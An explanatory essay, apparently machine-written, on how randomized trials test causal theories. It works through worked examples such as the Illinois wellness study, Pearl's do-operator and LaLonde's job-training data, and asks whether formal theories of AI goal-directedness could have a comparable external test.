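# Randomized experiments as the test of causal theories, and whether goal-directedness has a comparable test

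## Causation, randomized trials and the argument about goals

Theories of causation are mathematical systems for working out what will happen if someone intervenes in the world. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists built the main ones during the twentieth century, in rival notations. Unusually, many of their predictions can be tested by someone who doesn't know the theory but can run a randomized trial, an experiment in which chance decides which units receive which treatment. A smaller group of researchers, most of them working on artificial intelligence, would like an equally exact theory of goal-directedness (roughly, the degree to which a system acts as if steering the world toward some outcome) and of optimization (roughly, a process that pushes a system toward states ranking high on some ordering). Researchers still dispute the exact definitions of both. It is an open question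 whether any experiment could test those theories as randomized trials test theories of causation, and how much it matters if none can.

### A wellness programme in Illinois

Workplace wellness programmes cover more than 50 million American workers, and employers buy them partly hoping to lower medical bills. The obvious way to see whether they work is to compare employees who join with employees who don't. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) set up a programme at the University of Illinois with a health screening, an online questionnaire about health risks and a choice of weekly activities. Among employees who had the chance to join, those who completed the screening and questionnaire had medical bills $137 a month lower than those who did not. If the programme caused this difference, it saved more than $1,600 a year for each participant.

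In the year before the programme began, however, participants' medical spending already averaged $1,384 less than that of non-participants. They had also been more likely to use the campus gym and enter running events. Prior health was a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts the observed association between them. Healthy people signed up more readily, and they have smaller medical bills with or without a programme.

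When Jones and colleagues adjusted for such differences, using many facts about each employee from before the programme, the apparent saving shrank only a little, to $104 a month.

The lottery was more informative. It assigned 3,300 of the 4,834 employees enrolled in the study to a group that could join the programme and the other 1,534 to a group that could not. Because health could not influence the draw, the groups differed at the start only by chance. Comparing them implied that taking part raised spending by $18 a month, which was indistinguishable from zero. With controls added for precision, the estimate was a rise of $52. The margin of error was wide, but the 99% confidence interval excluded the supposed saving of $104. Participants also went to the gym about three and a half days a year more than non-participants, but the trial's estimate of the programme's effect on gym visits was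 roughly zero.

This settles the question for one programme at one employer. Reif, Jones and Molitor (2020) replied to critics in *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs*. They granted that a different programme might have different effects, but argued that comparing volunteers with non-volunteers is not a reliable way to find out. Confounding does not explain every conflict with earlier research, because the Illinois results also ruled out 21 of 22 estimates from previous randomized trials. Jones and colleagues suspect that disagreement arose because journals had favoured studies that found savings.

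### Seeing and doing

The wellness comparison went wrong because it used one kind of probability to answer a question about another. P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where we *see* x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone *sets* x from outside while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Ordinary probability theory has a symbol only for the first. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X=x), called the do-operator, to express the second. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture first given in 1996, Pearl (2009) illustrates the difference with a lawn. Seeing wet grass raises the probability that it rained, but wetting the grass yourself doesn't change that probability.

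Computing the second quantity requires a description of what influences what. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and a random term. To model an intervention, one performs what Pearl calls surgery, replacing the equation for the variable being set with the chosen value, and then solves the resulting equations.

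His smallest example is a machine with two parts, one that doubles its input (Y = 2X) and one that adds one (Z = Y + 1). Setting Y to 0 removes the doubling equation, so Z becomes 1 and X is unaffected. The same equations can also be written as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1. Someone who read those as the mechanisms would delete Y = Z − 1 instead and conclude that X becomes 0 and Z could be anything. The two versions are algebraically equivalent, so the arrows in the graph are needed to show which equation to remove.

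Observation and intervention can even lead to opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually show a particular symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug to anyone who shows it. The drug raises survival from 70% to 100% among resistant patients but cuts it from 30% to zero among everyone else.

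An observer who only watches this population sees that 74% of those who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't:

- P(survive | drug) = 0.74 and P(survive | no drug) = 0.32
- P(survive | do(drug)) = 0.25 and P(survive | do(no drug)) = 0.40

The second line shows what would happen if a health authority gave the drug to everyone, or to no one. The average causal effect is the mean outcome if everyone gets the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody does, which here is a loss of 15 percentage points. The drug looks good because about three quarters of the people taking it are resistant, compared with about one in twenty of those going without. A trial would reveal the harm because a coin toss would decide who gets the drug, whether or not they are resistant.

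### Why a theory of goals looks to causation

For a long time, people constantly used the idea of causation but could not define it. Pearl's lecture traces this history. David Hume reduced causation to habits of mind formed by seeing one thing regularly follow another. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, called cause and effect a "fetish" in 1911, and two years later Bertrand Russell compared the law of causality to the monarchy, a relic that survived because people wrongly thought it harmless. In the *Preface to the First Edition* of *Causality*, Pearl later announced that "causality has been mathematized", and questions that had seemed metaphysical had become exercises in elementary mathematics.

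Researchers in agent foundations hope for something similar. Their field tries to describe mathematically what it means for something to reason, have goals and act on them, including when it is a small part of the world it acts on. The name comes from a 2014 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the agenda's aim was deconfusion, by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He said that solving the agenda's problems would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe machine.

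He gave infinity as an example. At ten he was puzzled about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused. At twenty he had no such trouble, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He also cited Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell then put them into a few lines of mathematics that other people could use. The word has since spread, and the *Deconfusion* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, now applies it to any subject.

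Soares counted "optimization" among the ideas that had not yet received this treatment. He wrote that if someone pressed him on what he meant by it, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. A LessWrong commenter on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, thought part of the trouble was that MIRI used the word for two unrelated activities: finding the maximum of a function and changing the world to suit a set of preferences.

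Causation is also an attractive precedent because some researchers want to build the theory of goals out of causal parts. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues take agency to mean goal-directedness and set out to analyse it causally. The paper is part of a series in which Everitt, Hammond and colleagues present causal concepts as tools for understanding agents. DeepMind (2022) had already announced a formal causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. Support for the underlying causal theory may not carry over to such a definition. Even if the theory correctly predicted everything such a system does under intervention, people might still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

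### The argument

The following step-by-step argument is a reconstruction of the worry that theories of goals lack something theories of causation had. Several of its premises have defenders, but no single author is responsible for the whole argument.

1. Rival schools of thought about causation already accepted the randomized trial as a test of causal claims.
2. People can run a trial and read its result without using the mathematical formalism.
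3. The formalism makes predictions that a trial can refute.
4. The success of those predictions is part of how we know that the formalism captured causation.
5. Goal-directedness and optimization have no such test.

*Conclusion:* nobody can show a formal theory of goal-directedness or optimization to be right in the same way.

There is good evidence for premise 1. The main alternative to Pearl's graphs is the potential-outcome framework, where a potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have under a given treatment, whether or not the unit received that treatment. *Causal Inference* (2025) traces the framework to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments, so these experiments were part of it from the start. The two schools have often quarrelled over notation and over what to do without an experiment. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to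 Causality*, explains why most work in economics stays closer to potential outcomes, and Pearl complains in an interview that leading statisticians dismissed his diagrams as unscientific. But the schools agree about the experiment itself. As *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) puts it in the language of potential outcomes, randomizing makes the treatment independent of those outcomes by design.

That agreement is perhaps weaker evidence than it seems, because Pearl also reports a proof that the two frameworks are logically equivalent. A theorem in one is a theorem in the other, so they hardly count as independent evidence. The earlier history is better evidence. When Ronald Fisher argued for randomized experiments in the 1920s, a farmer wanted to know what the yield would be if the whole field got one fertilizer or the other. Fisher did not use a notation that could express this, and he offered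 no proof that randomizing would reveal it. According to Pearl, he persuaded the statisticians anyway. That also supports premise 2, although Pearl holds that his surgery on equations gives the procedure its formal rationale, which is some reason to doubt that the trial is wholly independent of the theory.

The Illinois study illustrates premise 3. Suppose someone had drawn a causal graph in which the measured facts about employees were the only confounders. The formalism would then have predicted a saving of about $104 a month, and the trial would have refuted that prediction. But a defender of the formalism could reply that the graph had left out a confounder, and draw a new one. A single failed prediction counts against a particular graph far more than against the rules for reasoning with graphs, so anyone who relies on premise 4 has to explain how the rules themselves could have been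 refuted.

Premise 4 is also the step for which the founders give the least support. In his preface, Pearl attributes the transformation of causality to clear definitions, resolved paradoxes and newly solvable problems. He does not mention a record of predictions confirmed by trials. The premise requires only that such predictions be *part* of the case, which is easier to defend, but the smaller the part, the less it matters that a theory of goals has no equivalent.

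Premise 5 claims that something does not exist, so one good counterexample would refute it. The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because "not in the same way" leaves other ways open. Bareinboim and colleagues liken the formalization of causation to that of computation, another everyday notion, which Alan Turing and others made exact in the twentieth century without using a randomized trial to test the result.

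### Five conditions for an external test

The argument therefore depends largely on what would count as "such a test". Here, a procedure is an external test of a theory if people can run it and interpret its results without relying on the theory, and if holders of rival theories agree in advance to accept those results. The five conditions below spell out this definition. They come from no published source and serve only to make the comparison between causation and goals exact.

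1. **The test needs none of the theory's vocabulary.** The Illinois trial required a lottery, a set of insurance claims and some arithmetic. A clerk who had never heard of a causal graph could have carried it out. A test of goal-directedness that began "first identify the system's utility function", meaning the function that scores outcomes by how far they satisfy its goal, would fail here if the existence of such a function was the point at issue.

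2. **Rival camps accept it in advance.** Agreement after the result is cheap, because each side can then keep the tests that went its way. Jones and colleagues archived their design and their outcome measures publicly beforehand, which is this condition in miniature.

3. **It can contradict the theory.** Some possible result must be one that the theory forbids. If a theorist can always find some goal that fits whatever a system happened to do, then observing the system tests nothing.

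4. **People can run it in enough cases.** A handful of successes might be luck, or might reflect a careful choice of easy examples. Causation itself meets this condition only in part. Pearl points out that nobody may randomly assign people to smoke, and that a government cannot set taxes by coin toss to see what happens.

5. **The verdict matters for what people use the concept for.** An employer deciding whether to buy a wellness programme wants to know what will happen to medical bills if she buys it, and a trial estimates exactly that. People who ask whether a machine has goals usually want to know what it will do in circumstances nobody has tried yet, or how it will respond when someone attempts to correct it. A test could satisfy the other four conditions by sorting systems neatly into two boxes, and be of no help with either question.

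## How a randomized trial tests a prediction of the do-operator

A researcher can calculate P(y|do(x)) from ordinary records and a causal graph, or estimate it by assigning x at random and counting the outcomes. If the two answers differ by more than chance would explain, something in the calculation was wrong.

An invented example illustrates both routes. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with a severe form of an illness (Z = 1) and half with a mild form (Z = 0). The records also show who got a drug (X = 1) and who recovered (Y = 1). The drug was given to 80% of the patients with the severe form and 20% of those with the mild form.

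| | Got the drug | Recovered | No drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The drug is associated with a recovery rate 20 points higher among severe patients and 20 points higher among mild ones, but 4 points lower among all patients combined. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that no statistical criterion can determine which comparison to believe. They used the same numbers in two examples. The separate tables gave the sensible answer when the third variable was the patient's sex, but the combined table did when it was the height of a plant, which the treatment itself affected.

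### Calculating the effect from the register

Suppose the hospital's doctors decide whether to prescribe the drug based on how ill the patient is. The causal graph has arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery and from the drug to recovery, so severity is a confounder. Setting X from outside deletes the arrow from severity to the drug and keeps the other two.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their introductory textbook, turn this deletion into a formula. Write P for probabilities in the hospital as it is, and Pm for probabilities after the deletion. Two things stay the same. The share of severe patients does not change, because prescribing differently doesn't alter how ill people were beforehand: Pm(z) = P(z). Nor does the recovery rate among patients with a given severity and a given treatment, because the body responds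 to the drug in the same way whoever decided to give it: Pm(y|x, z) = P(y|x, z). The derivation then takes four lines, in which Σ means adding up over severe and mild patients:

1. P(y|do(x)) = Pm(y|x), by the definition of the do-operator.
2. This equals Σ Pm(y|x, z) Pm(z|x), by the ordinary rule for splitting a probability into cases.
3. This equals Σ Pm(y|x, z) Pm(z), because without the arrow severity and treatment are independent.
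4. This equals Σ P(y|x, z) P(z), because of the two things that stayed the same.

The last line is the adjustment formula, and the register contains everything in it:

- P(recover | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%
- P(recover | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%

The predicted average causal effect is therefore +20 points, whereas the raw difference was −4. The raw figure for the drug weights the same 50% and 90% by each group's share of the patients who took the drug, which gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell do the same calculation for 700 patients, with sex as the third variable, and find a benefit of 5 points from a drug that looked harmful in the combined figures.

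### Why a coin toss gives the same quantity

If the hospital now runs a trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the toss replaces the doctor's judgement. Neither severity nor anything else about the patient then affects who is treated. The surgery on the causal graph represents this same change by deleting every arrow into the treatment.

Among trial patients who get the drug, the recovery rate is Σ P(y|x, z) P(z|x), as in line 2. Because the coin is independent of severity, P(z|x) equals P(z), and about half of each arm is severe. The sum becomes Σ P(y|x, z) P(z), which is line 4. In the trial, P(y|x) therefore equals P(y|do(x)), so we can get the causal answer by counting recoveries in each arm. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell present their derivation as a formal proof that randomization gives the quantity the experimenter wants.

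Z in this argument can be anything that influences recovery, including things nobody has thought of. A researcher who uses the adjustment formula has to know what influenced the prescriptions and have enough of it on record, which isn't necessary when a coin toss decides who gets the treatment.

The potential-outcome framework gets to the same place without a graph. Call a patient's two potential outcomes Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The textbook *Causal Inference*, by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, sketches a proof in two steps. Here they are for the drug arm, with E standing for the mean, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the recovery rate:

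1. E[Y|X=1] = E[Y(1)|X=1]. The outcome we observe in people who got the drug is their outcome with the drug. This is consistency.
2. E[Y(1)|X=1] = E[Y(1)]. People who got the drug do as well on it, on average, as the whole population would. This is exchangeability.

If severity is a confounder, the first step holds in the register but the second fails. Of the 500 patients who got the drug, 58% recovered. If the other 500 had taken it, 82% would have recovered, because four-fifths of them were mild cases. The recovery rate if all 1,000 had taken it is therefore 70%. Assigning the drug by coin flip makes the two groups alike, apart from luck, so about 70% of either group would recover on the drug. Hernán and Robins imagine a randomized trial in which research assistants misread their instructions and treat the wrong group, and the expected result is the same.

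### What "ideal" assumes

Both proofs concern an ideal trial, which Hernán and Robins say is unrealistic. The hospital's figures, with 500 patients in each arm and severity as a confounder, give an idea of how much the assumptions matter.

- Patients take what the coin assigns. Suppose 100 of the 250 mild patients in the drug arm feel well enough to skip it. Comparing the arms as drawn then gives +16 points, which is the effect of being offered the drug. Comparing people who took it with people who didn't gives about +12, because severity is once again influencing who takes it.
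- Nobody drops out. About 150 patients in the drug arm will fail to recover. If 50 of them leave before the final count, the recovery rate will look like 78% and the effect like +28.
- One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. NHS England's *Randomized Controlled Trials* gives the example of a participant who feels better on a new therapy and shares it with friends in the control group. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, mentions vaccines, whose benefit to one person can depend on how many others have had them. Randomizing whole households or schools contains some of this.
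- There is only one version of the treatment. If some patients take the drug daily and others weekly, the average for the arm describes neither.
- Assignment has no effect of its own. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell warn that assigning someone a drug may affect recovery differently from forcing it on them against their religious objections. Dahabreh, Ung and colleagues (2024), in *The role of assignment in defining and identifying causal effects*, argue by example that the effect of being assigned a treatment and following it need not equal the effect of the treatment itself.

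The result also has to apply to the people the prediction was about. In Dawid's example, a trial of men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches may not show how the treatment would affect a 20-year-old woman with a severe headache.

Even an ideal trial is right only on average. *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Pearl, 2018) discusses Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright's objection that any single trial can land far from the true average causal effect, because finite groups differ by chance. Chance differences in severity are less of a worry in a trial this size. With 500 patients in each arm, the share of severe patients typically differs between the arms by about 3 percentage points, which shifts the estimated effect by little more than 1 point.

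### A second graph that fits the same register

So far we have assumed that the arrow runs from severity to the drug. Suppose the register doesn't record when severity was assessed. A sceptic suggests that nurses assessed it after treatment had started, and that the drug itself causes the severe form of the illness. In her graph, the arrow runs from the drug to severity, and no arrow runs into the drug. We'll call hers the flare-up graph and the original the confounder graph.

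Both graphs fit the register exactly, so we cannot use it to tell which is correct. Under the confounder graph, severity comes first, then treatment, then recovery, so the probability of any kind of patient is P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x, z). Under the flare-up graph, treatment comes first, and the probability is P(x) P(z|x) P(y|x, z). The first two factors have the same product under both graphs. For severe patients on the drug, for instance, both products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding more patients to the register, even a million, would not help. Pearl calls such graphs observationally equivalent.

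They make different predictions about interventions. The flare-up graph has no arrow into X to delete, so P(y|do(x)) equals P(y|x), and the predicted effect is the raw difference of −4 points. The drug still adds 20 points to the chance of recovery at any given severity. But it raises the share of severe cases from 20% to 80%, and severity lowers the chance of recovery by 40 points, so the total effect is 20 − 0.6 × 40 = −4. Adjusting for severity would be a mistake here because it would remove the part of the drug's effect that comes from changing severity. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the same point about a drug that changes blood pressure.

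| Prediction for the trial | Confounder graph | Flare-up graph |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in the drug arm | 70% | 58% |
| Recovery in the other arm | 50% | 62% |
| Difference | +20 points | −4 points |
| Severe cases in the drug arm | 50% | 80% |
| Severe cases in the other arm | 50% | 20% |

The last two rows give the trial a second way to distinguish between the graphs. They assume that the trial's nurses assess severity at whatever point the register's nurses did.

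Suppose the hospital recruits 1,000 new patients of the same kind and puts 500 in each arm. If p and q are the recovery rates in the two arms, the standard error of the difference is the square root of p(1 − p)/500 + q(1 − q)/500. That is 3.0 points if the confounder graph is right and 3.1 if the flare-up graph is. The predictions are 24 points apart, or about eight standard errors. If the analysts choose the graph whose prediction is closer to the observed difference, they will choose the wrong one by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. With only 50 patients in each arm, the standard error would be nearly 10 points, and they would choose the wrong one about one time in nine.

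Investigators often adjust trial results to reduce the noise from chance imbalances, but the wrong adjustment could still spoil the test. If severity is a confounder, adjusting for severity measured *before* the coin toss would cut the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.8. Adjusting for severity measured afterwards would give about +20 whichever graph was right, because in both graphs the drug adds 20 points at each level of severity.

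### Three schools, one expected result

Statisticians disagree about what these numbers describe. Donald Rubin, who extended potential outcomes from experiments to observational studies, and his school treat each patient's two potential outcomes as the basic facts. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *Causality: The Basic Framework*, follow the motto "no causation without manipulation". Somebody could observe either outcome by giving the patient the corresponding treatment, but nobody will ever observe both.

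Pearl treats mechanisms as basic and derives potential outcomes by solving the equations that describe them. According to *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025), the main difference between the potential-outcome and structural frameworks is that potential-outcome theorists assume the functions that generate the outcomes, while structural theorists derive them.

Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach uses neither starting point. It begins with someone who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. She needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if she takes the aspirin and one if she doesn't. Other people's headaches are useful evidence only if they are relevantly like hers. The approach has a single outcome, Y, whose distribution may depend on the regime: someone imposes the treatment, someone withholds it, or matters take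 their usual course. A causal assumption is a claim that some distribution is the same in more than one regime.

In his version of the proof, Dawid separates the treatment someone selects for a patient from the treatment the patient gets. Selection is "ignorable" if, among patients who get the same treatment, the distribution of outcomes is the same whichever treatment was selected for them. This condition fails in the hospital's register if doctors prescribe by severity, because patients selected for the drug tend to be sicker. We can't check the condition from the register alone, since every patient got the treatment the doctor selected. Dawid thinks the most convincing reason to assume ignorability is that a randomizing device is known to have made the selection. He proves that if selection is ignorable, people who get a treatment in the ordinary course of the study have the same distribution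 of outcomes as people on whom someone imposes it.

So all three schools expect about +20 from the trial if the confounder graph is right, and about −4 if the flare-up graph is right. Dawid calls the potential-outcome version of the average causal effect "essentially the same" as his own, although he rejects the idea of two coexisting outcomes for one patient. He also works through a harder case, two successive treatments with a measurement in between, and gets the same formula by all three methods.

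In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) object to Pearl's usual assumption that the random terms in different equations are independent, because no experiment could fully check it. The prediction of +20 needs only a weaker assumption about what happens under one intervention at a time. Richardson and Robins also note that every approach relates a model of the world as we passively observe it to models of worlds in which someone intervenes. A trial lets people observe a world with an intervention directly, which is why all the approaches have a use for it.

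### Premises 1 and 3 in the hospital

Premise 1 of the argument about goals was that rival schools already accepted the trial as a test. In the hospital example, they have good reason to. Someone who believes the confounder graph must accept the result because the coin flip removes the arrow from the confounder to the treatment, and someone who believes the flare-up graph must accept it because her graph never had that arrow. Before the trial, each can work out from her own assumptions that the difference between the arms is the effect they disagree about.

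However, the disagreement is between people who accept one graph and people who accept the other. The three schools derive the same prediction from each graph, so the trial can settle how the hospital works but not which formalism is right. Premise 1 therefore lends little support to the idea that trials *selected* the correct theory of causation.

Premise 3, that the formalism makes predictions a trial can refute, clearly holds for particular graphs. A result near −4 would refute the confounder graph, and a result near +20 would refute the flare-up graph. A result of −20 would refute both, though someone defending the formalism's rules could blame a hidden confounder, as in the wellness study.

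That defence has limits. In the register, 29% of all patients took the drug and recovered, and 21% took it and did not. By consistency, those patients would have fared the same if everybody had taken the drug. How the other 50% would have fared is unknown, so recovery under do(drug) must lie between 29% and 79%, whatever the graph and its hidden confounders. The same reasoning puts recovery under do(no drug) between 31% and 81%. The effect must then lie between −52 and +48 points, and a large trial that found +60 would contradict every possible graph for this hospital. A defender might still say that the trial's patients differed from those in the register, or that the trial was not ideal. The limits are also 100 points apart, so few trials would find an effect close to either one.

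Pearl proposes a guessing game for readers who do not know his calculus. A challenger writes a computer model of some scenario and describes the scenario to an analyst, who uses a graph to guess whether the separate or the combined figures give the right answer. The challenger then checks the guess by simulating a randomized trial. This is a good test of the algebra, but it does not show whether real patients follow structural equations, because the challenger programmed the simulated patients to follow them.

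A better test of the rules would use real patients and a method of assigning treatment that the experimenters designed. For one month, the hospital assesses severity on arrival and assigns the drug by lottery, with an 80% chance for severe patients and a 20% chance for mild ones. The next month, it tosses a coin for everyone. The raw difference in the first month is misleading, but the adjustment formula turns that month's data into a prediction for the second. If the prediction failed by more than chance would explain, in trials that were otherwise ideal, a missing confounder could not be the reason, because the experimenters know everything that influenced who got the drug. The false assumption would have to be that recovery rates at a given severity and treatment stay the same when the method of assignment changes. All three schools rely on some form of that assumption, so a failure would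 count against all of them.

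## How causal predictions from observational data have fared against trials

In the two-month hospital test, the experimenters would control how patients got the drug in both months. Researchers have usually had less control, so they take an existing trial, find records of people outside it, and check whether a calculation from the records matches the trial's result.

### The job-training experiment

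The best-known comparison of this kind uses the National Supported Work demonstration, a 1970s American programme for people with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. Participants got up to 12 months of training in small groups, then help finding an outside job. The programme chose them at random from its applicants. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used the programme to examine economists' methods. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews his study and the forty years of argument that followed.

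LaLonde's male sample had 297 men who won a place by lottery and 425 who did not. In 1978 the first group earned $886 more on average than the second. LaLonde then replaced the men who had lost the lottery with men from two national surveys, 2,490 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and 15,922 from the Current Population Survey (CPS). The survey men started out earning much more, averaging about $19,000 (PSID) and $14,000 (CPS) in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment. LaLonde tested whether the usual statistical adjustments could still produce an estimate close to $886.

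These are four of his seven methods, with the estimated effect on men's 1978 earnings:

| Method | Men who lost the draw | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for everything on record, including 1975 earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

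LaLonde's choice of method hardly mattered when he used the men who lost the draw as the comparison group, but when he used the survey men, it could determine whether the programme appeared to harm or help. The third method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's earnings *changed*, so any lasting gap between the groups cancels out. It did best here, but an analyst without the trial would have had little reason to trust it over the others, because how well a model fitted the data gave almost no guidance.

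None of these methods used a causal graph, but the last row of the table corresponds to one in which the recorded facts about each man are the only confounders. The method in that row also assumes that earnings vary linearly with each of those facts and that training helps everyone equally. Either the graph or the assumption of linearity could have been wrong.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba argued that the problem was comparing trainees with men who were very different from them. They used the men in LaLonde's data whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the trial showed a larger effect of $1,794. For each man they estimated a propensity score, the probability of being in the programme given his recorded characteristics. They compared trainees only with men from the surveys who had similar scores, and got estimates close to the trial's.

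That success depended on the sample. Imbens and Xu find that most modern estimates are negative for LaLonde's original men, whose 1974 earnings are missing. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd had reported a similar pattern in 2001 and 2005. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025), Smith and Todd thought it crucial to remove lasting differences between the groups by looking at changes in earnings.

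Imbens and Xu also reanalysed Dehejia and Wahba's sample with several newer methods. With the CPS men as the comparison group, every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near the trial's estimate of $1,794. After they dropped people who had no counterpart in the other group, the estimates drew closer together and centred on the trial's estimate for the remaining men, $1,911. With the PSID men, the same procedure gave only negative estimates, while the trial's estimate was $306. The samples were small enough that chance could explain that gap.

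They then ran a placebo test, which doesn't need a trial. The training took place after 1975, so it cannot have changed what anyone earned in 1975. If an adjustment removes the confounding, the estimated effect of training on 1975 earnings should be about zero. The experimental data passed this test, but every method found a large negative effect when the comparison men came from either survey, the CPS or the PSID. The close match to $1,794 may therefore have been partly luck. The match also held only for the average effect. For particular kinds of men, the trial data gave effects between −$236 and $3,817, while the CPS comparison gave effects between −$5,667 and $7,102.

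The placebo test isn't conclusive, because it can't adjust for 1975 earnings. A bad result might only mean that 1975 earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis does adjust for. But it could also mean that something unrecorded, such as perseverance, affects both who trains and how much they earn.

Imbens and Xu advise analysts to find out how people came to be treated, use propensity scores to make sure that the treated and untreated groups overlap, look at how the effect varies between people, and run placebo tests. They also conclude that once the groups overlap, most methods give similar answers, and whether the confounders were recorded matters more than the choice of method. A more encouraging example they give is a survey of Massachusetts lottery players with six years of earlier earnings, which comfortably passed its placebo tests.

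Better software hasn't removed the difficulty. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues at Netflix, 2026) tested an AI agent on LaLonde's data, disguised so that the underlying language model could not reproduce the well-known experimental estimate of $1,794 from memory. The agent's median error was 19% with the CPS men as the comparison group and 52% with the PSID men. A second AI component, built to criticise the analysis, withheld approval of the PSID estimates in 19 of 20 runs because the groups overlapped so little.

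### Clinical trials and insurance records

LaLonde's experiment covers a single programme, and researchers have reanalysed its data for forty years. Medicine has many more trials to compare with observational estimates. In target trial emulation, researchers take the protocol of a trial, search medical or insurance records for patients who would have qualified, group them by the drug their doctors chose, and adjust for recorded differences between the groups.

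The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 trials using three American databases of insurance claims. The selection of trials favoured agreement. Heyard and colleagues explain in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* that the project chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria were measurable in claims. The correlation between the emulated effects and the trial effects was 0.82 overall and 0.93 among the 16 trials whose design the project could copy more closely, although the researchers made that split after the fact.

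Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cast a wider net and found 106 pairs of emulations and trials:

| | All 106 pairs | 62 closer emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two effects | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 79% | 87% |
| Same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

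The second row uses a lenient standard, since a small, noisy study will count as agreeing with almost any result. On average the emulations were not biased in either direction, but some missed by a large margin.

Some of those misses have an obvious explanation. Two emulations used records of American veterans, 98.8% of whom were men, to copy trials in which 66% of patients were men. Heyard and colleagues found that mismatches in RCT-DUPLICATE were associated with three features of the trials: treatment that began in hospital, patients stopping an existing medicine when they entered the trial, and drugs that took a long time to work. Wang and colleagues conclude that design differences are the main reason for disagreement, and that observational analysis can in principle get the right answer. Their own regression supports this only weakly, because the design features it retained accounted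 for about 10% of the variation in how well the emulations matched their trials. Chance explains some of the rest, and hidden confounding could explain some too.

Every emulation in the review came after the trial's result was published, so "prediction" is a generous word for them. Only 17 of the 49 papers had a public protocol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies that appeared before the corresponding trials. Across 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overstated the benefits of treatment. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which pooled 29 reviews, found no significant difference from trials on average but "extreme" differences in 43% of comparisons. Many of those studies were not designed to copy a particular trial, so careful imitation probably helps, but nobody has measured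 how much it helps when researchers don't yet know the trial's result.

### Adding the confounding afterwards

In all these comparisons, the true causal graph is unknown. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2021) avoid this problem in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* by starting with data from a trial and deliberately introducing bias.

The hospital trial from the previous section, which had 250 severe and 250 mild patients in each arm, can show how. For every patient, a computer randomly picks "drug" or "no drug", with an 80% chance of "drug" if the patient is severe and 20% if the patient is mild. The researcher keeps only the patients whose pick matches the treatment they got in the trial. This leaves about 200 severe and 50 mild patients in the drug arm, and about 50 severe and 200 mild patients in the other. Recovery is now 58% with the drug and 62% without it, as in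 the hospital's original register. The drug looks harmful again, but this time the researcher knows that selecting patients by severity caused this, and knows from the full trial that the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points.

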